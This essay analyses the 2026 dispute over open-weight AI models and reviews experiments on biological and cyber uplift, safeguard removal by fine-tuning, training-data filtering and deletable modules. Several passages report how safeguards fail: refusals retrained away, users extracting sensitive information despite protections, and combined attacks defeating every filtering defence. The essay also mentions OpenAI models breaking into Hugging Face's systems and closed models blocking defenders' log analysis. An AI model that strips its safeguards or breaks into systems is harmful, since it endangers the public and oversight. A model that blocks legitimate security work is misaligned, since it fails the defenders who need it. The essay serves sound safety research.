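The first argument in these letters and papers is that open weights let a start-up, university or hospital build on a strong model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. A hospital sorting appointment letters, for example, doesn't need the most expensive model. This argument is convincing for ordinary work, but because such work doesn't require the most capable models, it does little to settle whether those models should be downloadable, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

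The signatories argue that open weights create competition among developers and among firms that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. They say this should lower prices and stop a few companies from keeping most of the gains.

Open-weight models also give customers more control, because customers can keep their data in-house, adapt the model and move it to another supplier. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after Fable 5 went offline and cited the shutdown as proof that nobody could rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%, The Next Web reported. No government could have switched off a downloaded model this way, which protects customers but also means that nobody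 could switch off a dangerous one.

The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of the weights after release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they reject prohibition for two reasons, which the letter does not separate. One is that defenders need models as good as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The other is that outsiders who can examine a model will find its flaws and build better safeguards for it, as happened with open-source software.

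The first of these claims is much stronger because a security team can use a downloaded model on its own network whether or not anyone understands how the model works. The comparison with open-source software is weaker. A programmer who finds a bug can correct the faulty line, and users then install the update, but researchers who find a dangerous ability in a set of weights have no such line to correct, and a person who wants that ability will keep the old version. Open weights do help researchers study how models fail, so the claim has some merit.

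The letter also defends distillation, which its signatories call a widely used way to improve and evaluate models. They ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation, and propose targeted legal and commercial measures against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". They don't say how to distinguish such efforts from legitimate distillation. Collecting training data in breach of a closed developer's terms of service may or may not be unlawful, and people on both sides of that question can accept the letter's wording.

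The signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard allows fairly strict rules if a laboratory test can demonstrate a harm. But if somebody must suffer the harm first, governments would have to wait for an attack before acting, which is a poor policy for a risk such as a pandemic.

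### Who signed, and when

The letter's original 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and Andreessen Horowitz. Willison credits Microsoft with organising the letter, while Techdirt (2026) credits Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, made his first post on X about it.

OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend of 25 and 26 July, according to Axios. By early Monday 27 July, the list of signatories had doubled to 50, and Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026) named Anthropic and Amazon as the notable absentees. Amazon signed later that day. Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, announced the decision on LinkedIn, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). Amazon therefore held out for only three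 days, and the conflicting reports about it come from different hours of that Monday.

Nvidia's original has 25 names, so PPC Land can't be right to date all 77 signatories it reports to 24 July. The 77 probably reflect the list a few days later. Willison counted 235 on 2 August, and the total was above 270 a day later, according to Microsoft's page for the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

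The August list differs considerably from the first. It includes DoorDash, Uber, Spotify, Comcast and Siemens, which mostly buy AI or build it into other products. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, is also on it. None of the Chinese developers whose models prompted the dispute is on the list, and the text contains no reference to China.

### Amodei's reply

Before Amodei replied on 27 July, David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. In a post on Anthropic's website, Amodei denied that the company had ever asked for a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

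His argument depends on separating two dangers. The one that worries him most is that an authoritarian government, above all China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Whether the weights are public is irrelevant to that danger, since the worst model might be one that a state trains in secret for its army. The other is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will behave in ways nobody intended. Here he thinks open weights may add risk, because developers lose control of them. But he argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that a ban would protect companies like his from competition and said this had never been his aim.

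Amodei proposed three measures instead. The United States should refuse to sell advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and should stop them from being smuggled there. He argues that this would address the first danger directly, because China makes too few chips of its own to overtake American developers. It would also reduce the number of powerful models from developers beyond the reach of American law.

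He also wants policies to deter industrial-scale distillation, which he says brings Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier without the chips they would otherwise need. According to a footnote described by PPC Land, Anthropic thinks it can't handle this alone because the operators use large numbers of fake accounts, which it can often identify and ban only after they have collected a great deal of output.

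The remaining measure is mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei says the testing would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part. He thinks China might, since biological weapons threaten it too. That is possible, but he is asking China to cooperate on testing while proposing to deny it chips.

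Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that does badly in the tests. This omission matters more for open developers than for closed ones. If a test shows that a model can guide a novice through making a known virus, a closed developer can block such requests and suspend accounts, and might then persuade a regulator that the remaining risk is low. An open-weight developer has no such controls. The same test result could therefore allow one company to sell access and prevent another from publishing weights. Amodei argues that testing should determine whether open release adds risk and whether anything can reduce it, and he points to early research by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio on training models in separable modules. If such methods fail, neutral testing could in practice stop open releases above a certain level of capability.

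### The two documents compared

| Question | The July letter | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Should governments ban open weights? | No | No |
| Do open weights help access, competition and customers? | Yes, greatly | Yes, though on competition "at least for some use cases" |
| Do they carry distinct risks? | Yes: developers lose control, and changes are hard to trace or reverse | Yes: guardrails and monitoring are difficult, and nobody can withdraw the weights |
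| What should happen about distillation? | Protect the technique; use targeted measures against unlawful extraction | Use targeted measures, and deter industrial-scale operations |
| Do open weights make safeguards easier to develop? | Yes, because more people can examine a model | Not necessarily; the opposite is at least as likely |
| Does broad access favour defenders? | Yes, because they need models to match the attackers' | Not necessarily; biology may strongly favour attackers |
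| Should testing before release be mandatory? | No such request; ties protections to demonstrated harms | Yes, for every sufficiently capable model |
| What should happen with computing power? | More for American start-ups and researchers | Less for China |

The signatories and Amodei agree less about distillation than he suggests when he writes that the letter's targeted frameworks are "the same measure" as his. The signatories mainly fear that a crackdown will catch legitimate developers, while he mainly fears that too little enforcement will help China. A bill could fit the wording of both documents and still satisfy only one side.

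The two sides disagree about attack and defence partly because they have different fields in mind. The letter's examples come from cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it within days. Amodei's main example is a virus made from widely available materials, and developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in an emergency. Both sides could be right about their own field. If so, it might be reasonable to release the weights of a model with strong cyber skills and weak biology skills, and a single rule for all open-weight models would make little sense. Experiments can help settle how much the models add.

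### OpenAI before and after it signed

Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* said the two rivals were jointly warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The headline was stronger than OpenAI's statement. Its spokesperson said "advances in Chinese open-weight models are not an argument against openness" and that they showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI presented open source as part of widening access within that framework, but had not explained how the framework would treat open releases. It had also warned against distillation.

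On 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company believed in access and that having more models was good. Forlini, who was there, took this as opposition to a ban, though Brockman avoided saying so directly. The company signed within three days.

None of this required much of a change of mind, since the letter's text allows a company to oppose a ban while wanting government evaluation and objecting to unauthorised copying. The signature is harder to reconcile with the lobbying that Palazzolo and Efrati described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*. They reported that the two companies were raising alarms in Washington about Chinese open models and pressing for slower rivals such as Meta to undergo the same government reviews. OpenAI could reply that being alarmed about a model is different from wanting it banned, but the letter would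 not have told readers about the alarm.

After signing, OpenAI also endorsed a petition for tools to slow AI development. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Altman as trying to be on both sides of the divide. It reported that he wanted the government, rather than any single company, to make decisions about slowing down. OpenAI appears to support open weights as one part of the market, with the government reviewing the most capable systems. It is unclear how those reviews would apply to an open model more powerful than the ones OpenAI has released.

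### Shared thresholds in company safety policies

The companies appear closer on danger in their safety policies than in the letter and the reply. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which the developer must add protections. All nine cover biological and cyber threats. Eight of the twelve companies had signed the open-weights letter by 3 August, if SpaceX's signature counts for xAI and Google's for Google DeepMind.

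The biological thresholds are similar. Anthropic's CBRN-3 level (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) applies when a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy such weapons. OpenAI's "High" level applies when a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Microsoft's "High" level applies when a model gives someone with a science or engineering education meaningful help with a known threat, or helps an expert with a new one. Meta describes small groups of low or moderate skill succeeding at complex laboratory work. G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, refers to a person with only introductory biology experience.

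The policies use different baselines to measure how much a model helps an attacker. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If another company has already published equally capable weights, Meta could argue that its model enables nothing unique, but the results under the other two baselines would not change. Meta's test therefore has the same weakness as marginal risk. Its baseline suits a developer that releases weights in a market where others do too, although it could also apply to a closed model.

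On cyber, the policies generally cover models that automate or greatly strengthen serious attacks, for instance on critical infrastructure. OpenAI's policy refers to automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting important vulnerabilities. Meta's refers to the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. Anthropic is now the company most associated with warnings about open weights, but its policy at that time was less specific on cyber than Meta's. It listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, without the formal threshold it had for biological weapons.

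Nine of the twelve policies also contain conditions for halting deployment if protections are inadequate. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI all have such policies, and all signed the letter. They already accept, at least on paper, that a developer should sometimes hold back a model because of what it can do, before anyone has suffered harm. On testing, they therefore disagree with Anthropic mostly about whether the law should require it and who should judge the results. But the thresholds are broad enough that two developers could test the same model and disagree about whether it has crossed one.

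### Masnick's objection to Anthropic's measures

Two days after the reply, Techdirt editor Mike Masnick wrote on the site that Amodei rejects a ban while asking for restrictions on everything that makes good open models possible. Focusing on distillation, he argues that if mandatory tests catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hampers cheaper competitors. He also doubts the tests, since legal requirements can turn into paperwork that only the largest companies can afford. He dislikes chip controls too, but doesn't regard them as an attack on a rival's business model.

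Amodei had not seen Masnick's argument when he wrote his post, but the post partly answers it. He wants action on distillation chiefly because it helps an authoritarian state catch up, and testing wouldn't prevent that because China's army wouldn't submit a secret model to an American laboratory. Masnick's argument works against distillation controls as a protection from misuse, but it doesn't address Amodei's main concern. On testing, Amodei can point to the exemption for less capable models, which would spare most small developers but not an open-weight company that reaches the frontier.

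Even so, Masnick is right about the likely effect. Amodei himself says that distillation lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chips would ordinarily allow. If a crackdown worked, American users would have weaker free models, and Anthropic would face less pressure on its prices, even if the company never considered its own revenue. People who share Amodei's fear of Chinese military AI may accept these effects, but others will see little benefit in a crackdown.

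Masnick also relies on the history of open-source software, where public code has often led to faster fixes. He says Amodei gives little evidence that AI is different. Amodei's reason is that defending against a new virus is slow, but he offers no measurement of how much current models help an attacker. The letter's signatories also offer no measurements to support their optimism.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

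Nvidia launched this alliance on 27 July, the day of Amodei's reply, to promote open research and to ask regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The Next Web counted 37 members at the launch, and Anthropic was not one of them. Thinking Machines, a start-up run by former OpenAI staff, was a founding member but was not among the letter's signatories in early August. According to Axios, Nvidia said that the world needs both closed and open models and that people could misuse either.

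The alliance has better evidence than the letter did. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, which blocked the requests because the material looked dangerous. It used GLM-5.2 instead, and The Next Web reported that the model reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. This supports the claim that defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves, but it doesn't show that broad access helps defenders more than attackers overall. Closed developers could meet some of the need by giving vetted security teams access with fewer refusals, though defenders would still have to wait for a supplier's permission during an attack.

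### "Pacing the Frontier"

The day after Amodei's post, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems might soon do much of the research needed to build their successors, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so the employees asked for a way to slow down together if necessary. They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

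The petition covered in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* had that many signatures on its first day, and the number was still rising in August. Andrew Trask's tally, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists 546 signatories from Anthropic (9.8% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google and its DeepMind lab (1.9%). The percentages are rough because Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the petition as companies.

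The petition doesn't mention open weights, and someone can consistently support both it and the letter of 24 July. The two would conflict in practice if governments tried to slow AI research while a model capable of doing that research was free to download. A regulator could limit how many copies of a closed model are used for AI research by dealing with the few companies that run it, but if the weights were public, the regulator would have to find the computers running the copies. OpenAI acknowledges part of this difficulty in its endorsement, which includes "the open-source community" among those who should help design the tools.

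Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about human extinction from AI, thought the petition understated the danger. thezvi defends the mild wording, arguing that it let people sign who disagree about how large the risk is. But the wording also means that the number of signatories is weak evidence of how many would support an actual slowdown.

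### What a signature shows

OpenAI and Google did not sign the open-weights letter at first, but joined after their absence became news. Wanting to be listed among the signatories may have been a large part of their decision. The letter makes requests only of policymakers. It does not commit any signatory to publish a model, to keep publishing models, or to oppose a particular bill.

The companies could therefore sign the letter without changing their practices. When Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, backed it, he cited Gemma, its family of smaller open models, while Google kept its best Gemini models closed. Meta signed three months after launching Muse Spark as a closed model. When Amazon joined, Garman said parts of the letter needed further definition, though Amazon supported its broad direction. Amazon had good reason to avoid choosing between Claude and open-weight models, since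 its cloud service sells both.

Forlini was sceptical of the companies' talk of principle because each had a business reason to oppose a ban. Replit, a coding platform, wanted cheaper models, for example, and OpenAI probably didn't want officials deciding which models a company could offer. These motives are a good reason not to treat the number of signatures as independent evidence about safety, though they don't make the arguments wrong. The later signatories that mainly buy AI also have an interest much closer to the public's, at least on price.

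Anthropic did not sign the letter, but that is consistent with opposing a ban, since Amodei disagreed with two of the letter's claims and agreed with much of the rest. It is less clear whether the public denial matches what the leading labs say in private. According to PPC Land's account of Curi's report, one anonymous source said that every few months, leading labs or their allies brought officials a new plan for banning open models. The source named no company. An official could also interpret a request for sanctions on distillation as a request for a ban.

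## Experiments on biological and cyber risk from released weights

Researchers have tested some of the claims in dispute between Amodei and the signatories of the July letter. Some experiments estimate how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do, and others check whether safeguards survive once outsiders can retrain the model. Researchers have much less evidence on whether defenders gain as much as attackers. It would be unethical to have people try to make a dangerous virus, so biology experiments use stand-ins such as exam questions and harmless viruses.

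### The marginal-risk calculation

Marginal risk is the expected number of successful attacks with the released model minus the expected number without it. In each case, the expected number is the number of attempted attacks multiplied by the share that succeed. If 100 groups attempt an attack and the model raises their success rate from 1% to 3%, the expected number of successes rises from one to three, so the release adds two. Each later row of the table changes one thing about this invented case.

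| Invented case | Successes without the release | Successes with it | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model raises the success rate from 1% to 3% | 100 × 1% = 1 | 100 × 3% = 3 | 2 |
| The model also attracts 50 more attempts | 1 | 150 × 3% = 4.5 | 3.5 |
| The model also helps defenders, who stop half of the attacks that would have succeeded | 1 | 100 × 1.5% = 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Other available models had already raised the rate to 2.5% | 100 × 2.5% = 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

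Estimating harm from the number of successful attacks also requires knowing how much damage a typical one would do. For biological weapons, nobody has good figures for the damage, the number of attempts or the success rate without AI. Cyberattacks are far more common, but it is often hard to tell whether one would have succeeded without a model.

Experiments mostly measure how much better people or models do at particular tasks, which gives a ratio between two success rates. Interpreting that ratio also requires the baseline rate, because tripling a success rate of 1% adds two successes per 100 attempts, while tripling a rate of one in a million adds 0.0002 per 100. The last row of the table also shows why companies care so much about the baseline.

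### Beginners in a laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A senior author on a later laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), explains that it was still unclear whether a beginner could use such help to get results in the lab. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this question so far.

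Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, all the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block hazardous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

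Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The other results lean towards a small benefit from AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells (69% against 55%), though that difference was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis chosen after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about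 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If the success rate without AI were 1%, as in the invented example above, that range would mean between about 0.3 fewer and 1.6 more successes per 100 attempts.

Supporters of open release can quote the null main result, and those worried about biological attacks can quote the 1.4 figure. The trial team has encouraged both readings. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models did not substantially increase completion of complex procedures, while Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a positive trend. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, helped fund the trial and sat on its advisory board but had no authority over the design.

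Real attackers would face obstacles that the trial left out. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks rather than one continuous project. But the trial also included no trained biologists, who, Hong and colleagues suggest, may get more from a model because they can recognise a wrong answer.

The trial also used closed models from mid-2025, so it shows how much AI helps people who already have the internet, not whether released weights add anything when ChatGPT is already available. Open-weight models have since caught up with that generation. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models for the government, puts that model's overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Anyone with enough hardware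 can now download a model that is more capable overall than nearly every model the participants used. Repeating the trial with such a model would reveal more about open weights than any further analysis of the original.

### Beginners at a computer

Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found a much larger effect on written and coding problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did coding tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI.

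Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, which suggests that the participants used them badly and that more practised users would gain more.

Both studies used roughly the same generation of models, so the difference between 4.16 and 1.4 probably comes mostly from the tasks. A model can answer a written question directly but cannot hold a pipette or see that cells look unhealthy. In Active Site's trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

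Closed developers have taken computer-based results of this kind seriously. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's beginner trials, in which AI improved plans for acquiring bioweapons, contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. Supporters of open release can answer that a good plan is still far from a working weapon. Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. If closed models' safeguards are that weak, releasing weights adds less risk than it seems to. However, only 11% of participants used Opus 4, so this finding is weak evidence about the best-protected models.

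The study has other weaknesses. Participants knew whether they were using AI, some had experience of testing models, and a few found public versions of the questions online. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores. Nobody in the study did laboratory work, and the multiplier describes accuracy on test problems, so using it directly in the marginal-risk calculation would be a mistake.

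### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the published version refused unsafe requests, which is not very informative if users can retrain it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, instead retrained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and did not release the retrained versions. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who still couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

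After retraining, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. This was expected from earlier work on Llama 2, but this time the developer was reporting the result for its own model as it prepared to publish the weights.

Wallace and colleagues tested the retrained model on biology against o3 and three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical knowledge and lower than o3 on the other internal tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. It was still much worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

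In cybersecurity, the retrained model scored below o3 on every test. Neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The extra training helped little because most failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, not from a lack of hacking knowledge.

OpenAI drew two conclusions from this before releasing the weights, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Its Safety Advisory Group decided that even the retrained model did not reach the "High" level for biology or cyber in the company's safety policy. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored as high as gpt-oss or close to it.

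The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give the Chinese models the same retraining or tools. The researchers also used fairly simple tools and small training sets, so a determined attacker may be able to do more than the results suggest. OpenAI was also judging its own product, though outside groups commented on the work.

Like other measures of marginal risk, the comparison with other open models can also miss how small increases add up. Wallace and colleagues accept this and say developers should consider absolute risk too. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

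Both sides can use the study. An open-weight developer ran a demanding test without any law requiring it, which helps the case against new rules. But nobody can assume the favourable result holds for a later model, which helps Amodei's case for testing each one. The cyber findings have become outdated especially quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen since it began testing.

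### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If retraining can undo a refusal, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, tested this approach with AISI. In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the work, EleutherAI complains that researchers had mostly tried to adapt protections designed for closed models, and that users of an open model could remove these easily or even by accident.

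In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch. Some learned from ordinary text and others from the same text without documents related to biological threats. An automatic search flagged documents containing certain terms. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small classifier restored some of the harmless flagged documents for the final stage of training. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

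The filtered models did no better than chance on some questions about biological threats, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this much better than models protected after training, whose safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on unrelated text, as an ordinary business might do, did not restore the knowledge.

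But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it, for instance through a search tool. An additional safeguard, applied after training, made them worse at using it. An attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information defeated every combination of defences. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with such a search tool could find the information without the model's help. That is partly reassuring, but a beginner may need more help understanding a paper than finding it.

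These models were small by current standards. Muse Spark Open has more than 100 times as many weights, and a larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which costs far less than the millions of dollars that OpenAI had imagined. The tests also used harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, so good results show that the models lacked certain facts, but don't show that they would be useless to an attacker.

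OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that partly filtering training data does not limit a model's biology ability. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model's biology scores were about what they would expect given its general ability.

Developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). In October, AISI tested filtering on models that work with proteins rather than ordinary language, a type that developers usually publish openly. Filtering was effective and selective in these models too, but it did not necessarily withstand fine-tuning. Protein models are much smaller and narrower than chatbots, so this result does not overturn *Deep Ignorance*, but developers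 shouldn't assume that filtering will last without testing it on the model they plan to release.

### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering also removes knowledge that a vaccine researcher might need. Anthropic calls it a blunt instrument because a company that wants versions of a model with and without advanced virology would have to train each separately. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative from research by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio, which Amodei cited in his July post.

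One method adds small groups of extra weights, called modules, to each layer of the model, with one module per layer for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, most of the learning goes into the virology modules. The developer can later delete those modules, and the rest of the model should behave as if it had never seen the text.

The researchers began with a very small model trained on children's stories, where they could remove a topic such as aliens by deleting its module. They then trained models with 800 million weights on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed a subject almost as well as filtering the training data did, and the removal held up strongly when the researchers retrained the model on that subject. When they instead used a method meant to erase knowledge after training, retraining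 restored the knowledge almost fully.

On general text, the modular models performed close to an ordinary model trained on all the data. Roland and colleagues score a modular model by the fraction of the ordinary model's training needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. A score of 1 means no loss, and 0.5 means the modular model only matches the ordinary one halfway through its training.

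They repeated the test at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Removal worked better at larger sizes when each model was compared with an ordinary model of the same size. But the larger models were still better at virology in absolute terms than the smaller ones, and the absolute level is what matters to an attacker. If the trend continues, a frontier model could lose most of what it would have learned about virology and still be more useful to an attacker than any model in these experiments.

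Real training data often lacks accurate labels, which gives the method an advantage over filtering. When the researchers removed the labels from half the data, the modular model isolated the sensitive subjects better than filtering did. However, nobody has shown how to turn such a model into a chatbot that follows instructions, and Anthropic has not used the method in its products. The tests measured how well a model predicts specialist text, not how much it could help someone carry out an attack.

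AE Studio has used this work to promote an American open-weight model with the dangerous abilities removed before release. A company that only publishes weights gains little from switching modules on and off, since ordinary filtering would give it the one version it needs. The method would suit a company like Meta better, since it could keep the full model for approved API customers and publish a version without the dangerous modules. Open-weight supporters can reasonably object that hospitals and universities would then depend on a supplier for the missing modules, which is what they wanted open weights to avoid.

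Cybersecurity is harder to remove than virology because many users want a model that understands software well, including how it fails, while most can do without detailed virology. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity text but did not test whether the resulting model could still find and exploit flaws using its general programming knowledge.

### Government tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers in July 2026 and concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI rated its cyber capabilities about equal to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The strongest closed models were well ahead. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

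GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI used to test its safeguards. On biology, it answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI measured only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so a confident wrong answer would count as a safeguard failure even though it might set an attacker back.

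People who distrust Chinese open models can cite the biology result as evidence of weak safeguards. Supporters can reply that refusals matter little in any downloadable model because users can train them away, and CAISI says much the same. What someone could learn from GLM-5.2 after removing its refusals matters more, but the biology test did not measure that.

### How far open models are behind on cyber

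AISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models by release date. On 70 short cyber tasks, it matched the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

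AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, so a gap of four to seven months amounts to between half a doubling and almost a full one. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, put the news that the gap had shrunk under the half-joking line "The cyber-eschaton cometh", a reference to the end of the world.

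The finding is less dramatic than that, because GLM-5.2 matched models from before the jumps of April 2026, and AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. The network result is weaker evidence than the short-task results because it comes from fewer tests. But AISI didn't try especially hard to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

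### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber, and the agencies ran fewer tests than usual because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had completed it in six or seven. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, slightly higher than the figure in CAISI's earlier report, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious result on that test lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it in none of the 41 tasks, while the most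 capable models achieved it in 20 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

The strongest Chinese open model completed a full attack on a small network in one of ten runs, which left it far behind the frontier. Opponents of restrictions can cite that gap, while others can point out that anyone can download the model. One success in ten runs is too few to give a reliable rate. The agencies also tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so those models would help an ordinary customer less with an attack than their scores suggest.

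The simulated network had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it. The attacker also started with access to the network. The result therefore suggests a risk to small, poorly defended organisations more than to a bank.

A test by the security firm Irregular gave similar results. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Kimi K3 substantially more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but the model produced no verified solutions on the firm's hardest set of problems.

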